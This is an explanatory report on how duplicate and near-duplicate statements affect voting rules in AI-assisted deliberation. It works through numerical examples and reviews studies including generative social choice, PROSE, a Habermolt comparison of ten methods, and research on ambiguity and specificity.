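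Chooi and colleagues suggest two other ways to involve the voters. One is to make a statement's weight proportional to its total value to them, but this would again require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The other, used in their experiment, is to have a model pick a random voter and write from that person's perspective. If everyone who preferred the insult also proposed it, it would have a weight of 0.51 and win. If most of them would rather not propose it in the group's name, the frequencies would reflect that reluctance, which the rankings leave out. That is a better reason to count copies than a model's habits, provided the model represents the voters accurately.

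Veto power can also help a minority when every position has only one text. In the earlier example, 60 voters rank S, V, B and 40 rank B, V, S, where B means no change. If each position has a weight of one third, the 40 can block S because they prefer both V and B to it, and the combined weight of V and B (0.67) is greater than the other voters' share (0.60). The 60 can block B. Neither group can block V, so the compromise wins, whereas Schulze would elect S.

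If the generator then writes S twice, each text weighs one quarter. The 60 prefer both copies of S to V, and the copies' combined weight of 0.50 is greater than 0.40, so the 60 can block V. The 40 can no longer block the better copy of S, because V and B together weigh 0.50, which is less than 0.60. The extra copy therefore removes the compromise, which returns if the two copies are merged.

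## What do duplicates do when several statements are chosen?

Some systems publish a slate, a set of statements that together represent a group. Polis, Remesh and X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, use an algorithm to pick representative statements based on participants' ratings. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) says these systems treat a statement as representative if people who otherwise differ endorse it. If a system scores each statement separately, two paraphrases of a widely endorsed statement will both score well and can take two places on the slate.

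Suppose 100 voters are filling a slate of four, and this time the vague position has the majority. Sixty voters approve V1, V2, V3 and V4, four versions of "Young people should have more of a say in local decisions." The other 40 approve only S, the specific proposal for votes at 16. Every version of V has 60 approvals, so choosing the four most approved statements fills the slate with versions of V. Each of the four places represents 25 voters, yet the 40 supporters of S get none. If the pool had contained only one version of V, S would have come second and won a place.

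### Proportional approval voting

Proportional approval voting avoids this by giving each further statement that a voter approves less value. A voter who approves j statements on a slate adds

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to its score, and the slate with the highest total wins.

| Slate | From the 60 voters | From the 40 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions of V | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Three versions of V, and S | 110 | 40 | 150 |

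A fourth version of V adds only 60/4 = 15 points, whereas S adds 40.

The same protection applies to any group that is large enough for one place and agrees on a statement. Let n be the number of voters and k the number of places, and suppose at least n/k voters all approve a statement c, but the slate contains nothing that any of them approves. Adding c would raise the score by at least n/k points. Removing a statement lowers the score by 1/j for each voter who approves it, where j is the number of statements on the slate that the voter approves. Summed over all k statements, these losses come to at most one point per voter outside the group, or n − n/k in total. The smallest loss is at most a kth of that, which is less than n/k, so replacing the statement with the smallest loss by c would raise the score. A slate with the highest score therefore includes a statement that at least one member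 of the group approves, however many copies the pool contains. This property is called justified representation.

### The single transferable vote

The single transferable vote uses rankings and a quota. With 100 voters and four places, the usual quota is 21, the smallest whole number of votes that five statements can't all reach.

1. Elect any statement with at least 21 first places, and pass its votes above 21 to the next choices on those ballots.
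2. If no statement has a quota, eliminate the one with the fewest votes and pass on its votes, as in instant runoff.
3. Repeat until the slate is full.

If the 60 supporters of V divide evenly among its four versions, each version starts with 15 votes and S starts with 40. S wins a place immediately, and its 19 surplus votes transfer. Three versions of V take the other places, so the slate is the same as under proportional approval voting.

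A position is guaranteed a place if at least 21 voters rank all its versions above everything else. When the count eliminates one version, those voters' ballots pass to another, so if no version has won by the time only one is left, that one reaches the quota.

Support beyond a whole quota is less secure. Suppose 35 voters rank A1 and A2 as their top two, in either order, and four rivals have 17, 16, 16 and 16 first-choice votes. If the 35 split 18 to 17 between A1 and A2, a rival with 16 votes is eliminated first. If its votes then pass evenly to A1 and A2, both win places. But if 30 of the 35 prefer A1, it wins at once and passes its nine surplus votes to A2, which then has 14 and is eliminated next. Position A gets one place instead of two because more of its supporters prefer the same wording.

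Proportional approval voting gives A two places in both cases if each voter approves every version of their favourite position. Choosing two versions of A and the two strongest rivals scores 85.5, while choosing one version of A and three rivals scores 84. But if voters approve only the wording they like best, A's approvals split in the same way as its first-place votes.

### What independence of clones can mean for a slate

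Tideman's definition concerns a single winner. With one place to fill, the single transferable vote is the same as instant runoff. Elkind and colleagues report that instant runoff was the only well-known rule Tideman examined that met his criterion. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) shows that a version of instant runoff that lets voters rank statements equally also meets it. Proportional approval voting with one place is the same as ordinary approval voting, and copies don't affect the result if voters judge each statement by itself.

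When several statements are chosen, one could require that adding a copy never changes which statements outside the clone set win. This requirement is incompatible with proportional representation. Suppose there are four places and the pool contains only V1, S and two statements that nobody approves, so all four win. If V2 is then added, the 60 supporters of V have a claim to two of the four places because they make up more than half the voters, and the supporters of S have a claim to one. One of the unpopular statements must then lose its place.

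A weaker requirement is that adding copies never removes a group's claim to a place among the chosen statements. Proportional approval voting meets this requirement in the form of justified representation. The single transferable vote meets it for each full quota of voters who rank all versions of a position above all other statements.

Another possible requirement is that further copies make no difference once every position has as many copies as there are places on the slate. Proportional approval voting meets it for exact copies, because a slate's score depends only on how many versions of each position it contains. But choosing the most approved statements also meets it, because four versions of V already fill the slate and a fifth can do no further harm.

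Both of these weaker requirements still allow copies to have some effect. If the generator writes S twice, a slate with two versions of each position scores 90 + 60 = 150 under proportional approval voting and ties with the earlier winner. The tie seems reasonable, since 40 voters deserve 1.6 of the four places.

A position may therefore need several texts to receive its full share of a slate, and merging near-duplicates can keep it from getting that share. If each position had one text, a group of 60 voters and a group of 40 would get one place each. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, a 2025 paper by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, gives a more extreme example in which nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A slate with one equally long statement for each side could then be highly misleading. To avoid this, a system could publish one text per position with the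 number of people it represents.

### Generative social choice

The rules above choose from a finished pool. In generative social choice, a language model writes statements as the slate takes shape. Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced the approach in *Generative Social Choice*, first released in 2023 and later revised. For n people and k places, it works as follows, with n/k rounded to a whole number:

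1. Ask the model for the statement that maximises the (n/k)th-highest rating among the people who remain.
2. Add this statement to the slate and remove the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

In the example, each round removes 25 people. If everyone rates their own position highest, two of the first three rounds produce a version of V and the other produces S. This leaves 10 supporters of V and 15 of S. The last statement has to suit all 25, so the model must look for the best compromise between the two positions.

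The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. It requires an assignment of every person to one statement on the slate, with n/k people per statement, rounded up or down. Under this assignment, there must be no coalition, alternative statement and rating level θ that meet all of these conditions:

- The coalition has at least n/k members.
- Every member rates the alternative at θ or higher.
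- Every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

The alternative can be any possible statement, including one that the model never wrote. Fish and colleagues prove that the procedure always meets this standard if the model finds the best statement in every round and predicts every rating correctly. At the start of the first round that removes a member of some coalition, the whole coalition is still present, so at least n/k of the remaining people rate the alternative at θ or higher. The chosen statement must do at least as well, so everyone removed with it, including that member, rates it at θ or higher.

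The guarantee doesn't protect every member of a coalition, because one satisfied member is enough to prevent a violation. But a stricter standard may be impossible to meet. In one example with six people and three places, every slate and assignment leaves two people who would both prefer some other statement to their own.

How often a perfect model would write a position makes no difference, because the procedure uses the model to find the best statement. A position that appears once in 100 samples can win as easily as one that appears 99 times. But under Chooi and colleagues' proportional veto core, that frequency affects voters' power to block.

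### How frequency and repetition can return

Real models don't always find the best statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* criticises the approach for assuming that the model's response maximises the stated objective. Fish and colleagues found that a single prompt to GPT-4o didn't do this well, mainly because the model was poor at identifying people who could agree. Their program therefore groups people with similar views, has the model write a statement for each of several groups, and adds unused statements from earlier rounds. It then picks the candidate with the best predicted ratings. This recreates a small pool, which may lack positions that the model rarely writes or writes badly.

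Boehmer and colleagues calculate how much such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model's statement always has at least γ times as many supporters as the best statement would have, and all predicted ratings are correct. The minimum size of a coalition covered by the guarantee then grows by a factor of 1/γ. With 100 people and four equal places, a γ of 0.8 raises the minimum from 25 people to 32, so the guarantee still protects the 40 supporters of S. A γ of 0.5 raises it to 50, so they lose that protection. Errors in the predicted ratings weaken the guarantee further.

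For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and that organisers adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation. This check could expose a position that people hold but the model did not write.

Repeated statements can also appear because the procedure allows them. Fish and colleagues let a slate contain the same text more than once, since people in different parts of the population may have identical views.

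### The pilot studies

An early pilot covered chatbot personalisation. For the revised paper, Fish and colleagues studied opinion on abortion in August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents, a sample that matched the population on gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered open questions, summarised their position in three sentences and rated five example statements. The procedure used these answers to produce a slate of five statements. As a baseline, GPT-4o wrote another five from the free-text answers in a single step.

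A new sample of 100 people then rated all ten statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

| Result | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
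| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest coalition preferring a statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who all rated the same statement from the other slate at or above some level and rated their assigned statement below that level. A violation would need 20 such people. Neither slate reached that number, but the test covered only a few alternatives. The advantage over the single prompt is small. Choosing the assignment after seeing the ratings also makes both slates look better than a fixed assignment would.

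The researchers call three of the five statements on the winning slate "very similar". All three support legal abortion as a private healthcare decision, and most groups of participants rated them alike. Three statements out of five is roughly proportional, because about 60 of the original 100 participants preferred one of the two example statements closest to these three. Merging the three would have left that view with one statement out of three. About eight participants preferred legal abortion in the first trimester with restrictions afterwards. No statement on the slate took that position, but the group was too small for the guarantee to protect it.

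Assigning 20 people to each statement also affects how the test treats repeats, because a slate gains from having three texts that suit 60 people. If everyone could choose their favourite statement, replacing one of the three with the first-trimester position might raise the average rating.

Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of places with a limit on total words, so that a large group can have one long statement instead of several paraphrases. They tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in a Polis discussion about Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, scored from 1 to 6 how well they represented each person. PROSE averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 across the four sets, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four other methods. In the reviews of an obesity drug, PROSE's lead over two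 of those methods was not statistically significant. These scores are weaker evidence than the abortion ratings because no participant rated a slate.

Even with flexible lengths, the slates were "a bit fragmented", with several statements for similar opinions. PROSE first looks for statements that enough people would rate very highly, and lowers the required rating when it finds no more. A long statement for a large group may narrowly miss the initial rating, while a short one for part of the group meets it. PROSE then removes the people whom the short statement represents. By the time the required rating is low enough for the long statement, too few of its supporters are left. One slate on a birth control pill contains two separate statements that the drug "wreaks havoc" on emotions. Because this repetition comes from the order in which PROSE adds statements, a more varied generator wouldn't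 necessarily prevent it.

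## Do duplicates, or their removal, change how specific the winner is?

Duplicates can help either a vague statement or a specific one win, depending on the voting rule and on which statement the generator repeats. Merging duplicates can also help either kind, depending on which text represents the merged group. No published experiment appears to have compared the specificity of winners before and after deduplication, so this answer rests mostly on worked examples, with some indirect evidence from a comparison of methods on Habermolt and two studies of how people respond to vague wording.

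### Exact clones

A clone-proof rule picks its winner from the same set of clones no matter how many copies the pool contains. If the copies differ only in phrasing, the winner is therefore about as specific as it would have been without them.

Under plurality and Borda, duplicates can change how specific the winner is. In the 60/40 electorate, where the majority prefers the specific statement, adding a second copy of that statement makes the vague one win under plurality. Under Borda, adding a second copy of the vague statement can also make the vague one win. If the majority preferred the vague statement instead, duplicates could help the specific one in the same two ways.

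A generator could still bias the results consistently by repeating one kind of statement more than the other. A prompt for common ground may well produce more copies of general statements than of specific ones. Plurality would then make a general statement less likely to win, because the copies would split its votes, while Borda would make one more likely to win.

### Rival deadlines

Specific statements often differ in a single parameter, such as an amount or a date. Two such statements look like duplicates, but voters may treat them as rivals. Suppose a council asks residents how quickly it should answer complaints, and the generator writes three statements:

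- 30-day: "The council must answer every complaint within 30 days."
- 60-day: "The council must answer every complaint within 60 days."
- Vague: "The council should answer complaints promptly."

One hundred voters rank them as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30-day | Vague | 60-day |
| 34 | 60-day | Vague | 30-day |
| 15 | Vague | 30-day | 60-day |
| 15 | Vague | 60-day | 30-day |

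Supporters of the 30-day limit may see 60 days as permission to delay, and supporters of the 60-day limit may think 30 is unworkable, so both would rather have no number than the other side's.

Plurality elects the 30-day statement with 36 votes, against 34 for the 60-day statement and 30 for the vague one. Schulze elects the vague statement, the Condorcet winner, which beats the 30-day statement by 64 to 36 and the 60-day statement by 66 to 34. Instant runoff eliminates the vague statement first, because it has the fewest first places, and then elects the 30-day statement by 51 to 49. Schulze and instant runoff are both clone-proof, but they choose winners of different specificity from the same ballots, even though the pool contains no exact clones.

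A program that compares wording would probably merge the two deadlines. They share eight of their ten distinct words, and this overlap of 0.80 is higher than the 0.72 that Frias found for a typical reversal. A test of mutual entailment should keep them separate, because the 30-day limit entails the other but not vice versa.

Similarity in the votes is very different from similarity in wording. Seventy of the 100 voters rank the vague statement between the two deadlines, so α for the two deadlines is 0.7, while the average for a pool of three is 0.33. For the vague statement and either deadline, α is only 0.15. A program that looked for near-clones in the rankings would pair the vague statement with one of the deadlines before pairing the deadlines with each other.

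If the program merges the deadlines, the vague statement wins under both plurality and Schulze, by 64 to 36 if the program keeps the 30-day text and by 66 to 34 if it keeps the 60-day text. Merging therefore changes the plurality winner from a specific statement to a vague one but doesn't change the Schulze winner.

The change under plurality is arguably an improvement, since 64 voters prefer the vague statement to the 30-day limit. But it happened because the program wrongly treated competing statements as duplicates, and it deleted the favourite of 34 voters without their input.

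Plurality doesn't always favour the specific side when duplicates are left unmerged. Voters who want a specific statement can split over which number it should contain, while a vague statement has no number to split over. If the 70 voters who want a deadline divided almost evenly over three deadlines instead of two, no deadline would have more than 24 votes, and the vague statement would win with 30. This resembles vote splitting among clones, but a clone-proof rule needn't prevent it, because statements with different deadlines aren't clones.

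A small change to the example shows that exact clones can also differ in specificity. If all 30 voters who put the vague statement first ranked the 30-day limit second, every voter would rank the two next to each other, and they would be exact clones. Instant runoff would still elect the 30-day limit, and Schulze would still elect the vague statement. Both results are compatible with independence of clones because both winners belong to the same clone set.

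### How specific should the representative be?

Instead of keeping one of the two deadlines, the program could write a new statement for the merged group: "The council must answer every complaint by a fixed deadline." This is more specific than "promptly" but leaves out the number. If both camps prefer it to the vague statement, it wins 70 to 30. Whether the winner is vague or more specific can therefore depend on which text represents the merged group.

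The two camps may not both prefer the new text. Suppose supporters of each deadline value their own number at 10, the other number at 0 and the vague statement at 4. If they think either number is equally likely to follow, a fixed deadline is worth 5 to them, and they prefer it. If they value the vague statement at 6 instead, both camps would support the fixed deadline only if each thought its own number was more likely, and at least one camp would have to be wrong.

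The group would still have to choose a number later. If it voted between the two deadlines, the 30-day limit would win by 51 to 49. The group would then have rejected the vague statement by 70 to 30 and adopted a rule that 64 of its members like less.

Real votes can also leave the meaning of an option unclear. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) cite Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum, which failed by about one percentage point. The question left real doubt about what a "Yes" would have authorised. A later Canadian law lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

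Adding the vague statement without deleting anything can also make it win. In the table below, all 100 voters rank the fixed deadline second, while 30 rank the vague statement first and the other 70 rank it third.

| Statements on the ballot | Plurality winner | Instant runoff winner | Schulze winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day, 60-day, vague | 30-day | 30-day | Vague |
| 30-day, vague | Vague | Vague | Vague |
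| 60-day, vague | Vague | Vague | Vague |
| Fixed deadline, vague | Fixed deadline | Fixed deadline | Fixed deadline |
| All four | 30-day | 30-day | Fixed deadline |

With all four texts on the ballot, the fixed deadline beats each of the others head to head, so Schulze elects it. Under this rule, the gain in specificity comes from adding the new text, not from removing the old ones. Plurality and instant runoff still elect the 30-day limit, because nobody ranks the fixed deadline first while the 30-day and 60-day texts are both available. Without the 30-day text, its 36 supporters would rank the fixed deadline first, which would then win under both rules even if the 60-day text stayed.

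This choice already arises when programs merge texts for other purposes. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) describes a method for cataloguing the claims in large collections of text. A program groups similar claims, then people correct the groups and give each group a representative claim, phrased at the level of abstraction that its members support. For the two deadlines, the representative claim would presumably be the fixed deadline, which they have in common.

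*Re:CAP* (2026), a method for checking whether AI systems retrieve the documents they need, favours general labels more strongly. It groups "India's World Cup wins" and "Australia's World Cup wins" under "Cricket World Cup winning countries" and keeps the most general label. This is reasonable when the aim is to count topics, but on a ballot the same rule would favour general statements in every merge. If the program grouped the vague statement with the two deadlines, the vague statement could be the only one of the three left to vote for.

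### Ten methods on Habermolt

The closest evidence on specificity comes from Habermolt, which uses the Schulze rule to pick a winner from statements that its agents write and rank. Low and colleagues compared this procedure with nine others, using the opinions and user profiles from ten deliberations on the platform. They wanted statements that participants would recognise as their own (representative) and that a policymaker could use to draft a policy (actionable).

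The judges were two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, that had written none of the statements. To score representativeness, a judge read one agent's profile and opinion and chose between the method's statement and a baseline statement, which a model had written from all the opinions in a single step. The judge made each comparison twice, with the order of the statements swapped, and the researchers counted only comparisons where both verdicts agreed. The score is the share of these comparisons that the method won, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition.

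For actionability, each judge gave the statement the highest level that it fully met on this scale:

1. A principle or goal, with no actor, mechanism or commitment.
2. A direction, without details such as who acts, what counts as compliance or how anyone enforces it.
3. A concrete measure with a named institution or mechanism, but without an important detail such as a timeline or threshold.
4. A specific actor and action with at least one binding parameter, so that an official could draft a regulation from it.
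5. A text that reads like existing legislation.

On this scale, "promptly" would probably score 2, the fixed deadline 3 and the 30-day limit 4. The researchers adopted these descriptions after a looser prompt led the Claude judge to give 95 per cent of statements a 2.

The ten methods differed in who wrote the statements and how the system chose among them. Three used a single prompt and no vote. Two used the platform's own pools and rankings. Two had agents rank 15 statements written by a model, and the last three used an "anchored" pool, in which each agent started from its own user's opinion. The results below give the GPT judge's score first, then the Claude judge's.

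| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, baseline | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Single prompt, "be specific" | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Single prompt, strongest position | 0.42, 0.71 | 1.7, 1.1 |
| Habermolt's pool, Schulze | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Habermolt's pool, Bradley–Terry | 0.57, 0.88 | 2.3, 1.6 |
| 15 different policies, Bradley–Terry | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |
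| 15 strong positions, Bradley–Terry | 0.14, 0.23 | 1.9, 1.3 |
| Anchored pool, Bradley–Terry | 0.20, 0.37 | 1.8, 1.5 |
| Anchored pool, most acceptable of the top three | 0.23, 0.42 | 1.9, 1.3 |
| Anchored pool, most disagreeable | 0.13, 0.11 | 1.9, 1.2 |

Low and colleagues describe a frontier between representativeness and actionability. A method is on it if no other method does at least as well on both and better on one. Under both judges, the frontier consists of Schulze on the platform's pool, Bradley–Terry on the same pool, and the prompt that asked for a specific statement. Schulze is the most representative and the specific prompt is the most actionable. Their explanation is that a statement close to every agent's view has to stay near what the agents already share, which leads to generic language, while naming an actor or a deadline takes a position that some agents won't endorse.

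The size of this trade-off depends heavily on the judge. In the GPT judge's scores, moving from Schulze to the specific prompt raised actionability by 1.7 points but lowered representativeness from 0.62 to 0.26. In the Claude judge's scores, actionability rose by 1.4 points and representativeness fell only from 0.93 to 0.87. Low and colleagues conclude that agents don't recognise the specific statement as theirs, but only the GPT judge's scores support this. The Claude judge chose that statement over the baseline in 87 per cent of its consistent verdicts.

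A less representative statement isn't necessarily more actionable, either. The most disagreeable statement from the anchored pool was the least representative under both judges, but scored only 1.9 and 1.2 on actionability.

The comparison between Schulze and Bradley–Terry, which used the same statements and rankings, bears most directly on clone-proofness. Bradley–Terry gives the same order as Borda when every agent ranks the whole pool, so it isn't clone-proof. Yet the two methods' winners scored almost the same for actionability, at 2.2 and 2.3 under one judge and 1.5 and 1.6 under the other. Over ten deliberations, a difference of 0.1 in the mean score is one point in total.

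This doesn't show that duplicates had no effect, because Low and colleagues didn't count the clones in the pools. If there were few clones, or if every position had a similar number of copies, the two rules would often agree anyway. Duplicates could also have favoured vague statements in some deliberations and specific ones in others, leaving the average unchanged.

More varied pools didn't produce more actionable winners. The anchored pools were two to three times as diverse as those from the standard prompt, but their Bradley–Terry winners scored 1.8 and 1.5 for actionability, against 2.3 and 1.6 for winners from the platform's own pools. The 15 deliberately different policies scored 2.3 and 1.8. These comparisons don't test deduplication, because the methods changed who wrote the statements and how, rather than removing repeats from a fixed pool. But they give little support to the idea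 that repetition kept the winners vague.

The wording of the prompt made a much larger difference. The baseline prompt already included a request for a specific statement without hedging, and the resulting statements scored 1.8 and 1.4. The "be specific" version included instructions to name mechanisms, institutions or actions and to say who does what by when. Its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9. A general request for specificity therefore seems to achieve little without an explanation of what a specific statement should contain.

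The platform's ranking prompt also included the instruction "Rank vague statements LOW," so the rankings don't show how the agents, let alone their users, would have ranked vague statements without it. Even so, the winners scored only about 2. The agents may have had few specific statements to choose from, or given more weight to the other criteria in the prompt, such as agreement with the user's values.

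No people rated the statements in this comparison, and the judges' disagreement over the specific prompt is a reason not to treat their scores as a substitute for human ratings. The measure also looked fragile in an earlier version with one GPT judge, where the win rates changed considerably depending on which model had written each statement.

Low and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants both qualities could have a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. But in the deadline example, a model that changed "promptly" to "within 30 days" would replace the winner with a statement that 64 of 100 voters rank below the original, so the group would need to vote again on the rewritten version.

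### Do people endorse vaguer statements more?

If people generally preferred vague statements, a fair count of their votes would often produce a vague winner, with or without duplicates. Tessler and colleagues raise this possibility, warning that expanding the Habermas Machine's procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement could lead to short, bland statements, although the machine's statements for small groups were informative.

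Dong and colleagues tested a related idea, that ambiguity helps people agree by postponing disputes about how to apply a statement. They define ambiguity as disagreement among raters about which concrete cases fit the statement. If p is the average share of verdicts that a case fits, the score for that case is

4p(1 − p).

Disagreement on a case is 0 when all verdicts agree and 1 when they divide evenly. A statement's DELTA score, which measures its ambiguity, is the average disagreement over many cases. Suppose the council answers a complaint after 45 days. Raters should agree that this breaks the 30-day limit and meets the 60-day limit, but they may well disagree about whether it is "prompt".

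A detailed statement can still be ambiguous in this sense if it contains a term that people interpret differently, and everybody may understand the consequences of a loosely worded one. A measure of how concrete a text's words are had little relationship with how much people actually disagreed about 20 university speech policies.

The researchers first examined four public discussions on Polis, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Polis divides participants into groups that vote alike, and each of these discussions had two main groups. The researchers scored each statement by its rate of agreement in whichever group liked it less, so a high score required support from both. Ambiguous statements didn't score reliably higher in any discussion. In the energy discussion, they tended to score slightly lower, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30,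 depending on the minimum number of responses a statement needed.

The researchers then analyzed the Habermas Machine's statements from 203 rounds of a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom. They used only rounds in which at least one member initially supported the proposal and at least one opposed it. These rounds produced 1,706 ratings of winning statements. As the statements became more ambiguous, the share of "strongly agree" ratings fell significantly, while "slightly agree" and neutral ratings became more common. The share of people who disagreed changed only modestly. Ambiguity apparently made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over many opponents.

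This evidence counts against a general preference for vague statements, but it is correlational. Divided groups may both receive more hedged statements and agree with them less strongly, so the hedging may not cause the weaker agreement. Requiring each group to have at least one supporter and one opponent only partly solves this problem, because a group divided four to one is still closer to agreement than a group divided three to two.

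The analysis also covers only winning statements, each of which had already beaten the other finalists. It can't show whether a vague statement would beat a specific one on the same ballot, and neither can people's ratings of a single text. In the deadline example, supporters of each number might agree only slightly with "promptly", but it could still beat both deadlines because each group dislikes the other's number more.

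The ambiguity scores came from simulated raters. For the speech policies, these scores had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people, which is moderate at best. Dong and colleagues didn't check this for the Polis or Habermas Machine statements. They also didn't control for statement length, and the Polis texts were machine translations.

A smaller experiment looked at what people write when trying to win support. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 university students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic to foreign applicants. A language model predicted how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a draft, and the students revised their drafts to raise the total. The students with the most support received a $50 bonus. Some students could read and hear the interviewees' reasons, while others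 saw only the distribution of predicted support.

One student in the second group said they tried to make a statement neutral by adding words that "mask the meaning". A student who did have access to the reasons observed that saying less seemed to work better. Predicted support rose from near 50 per cent to about 70 to 75 per cent in both groups.

These remarks suggest that people may turn to vagueness when they want a higher score, but the experiment doesn't show that vagueness raises the score. On a scale from 0 to 3, specificity averaged 1.68 for students who could see the reasons and 1.57 for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The score was also a model's prediction of support, so a trick that raised it might not have raised actual support among the people the model represented.

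The topic had a clearer effect on specificity than access to the reasons did. With scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100, students who could see the reasons averaged 67.9 for the minimum wage and 44.0 for hiring, while the other students averaged 61.9 and 41.7. Students were asked what the minimum wage should be, which invited a number, but for hiring they were asked whether companies should have a preference. Familiarity may also have contributed, since most of the students interviewed knew less about hiring policy. The wording of a deliberation question could likewise affect how specific the candidate statements are before anyone votes on them.

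The Habermas Machine's public data, which includes the text of each finalist and the participants' rankings, could support a more direct test of deduplication. Researchers could have people rate each finalist's specificity and identify pairs that seem to say the same thing. They could then remove either text from each pair, recalculate the winner under several rules and compare its specificity with the original winner's. Because the same people ranked all the texts on a ballot, differences between united and divided groups wouldn't distort the comparison.
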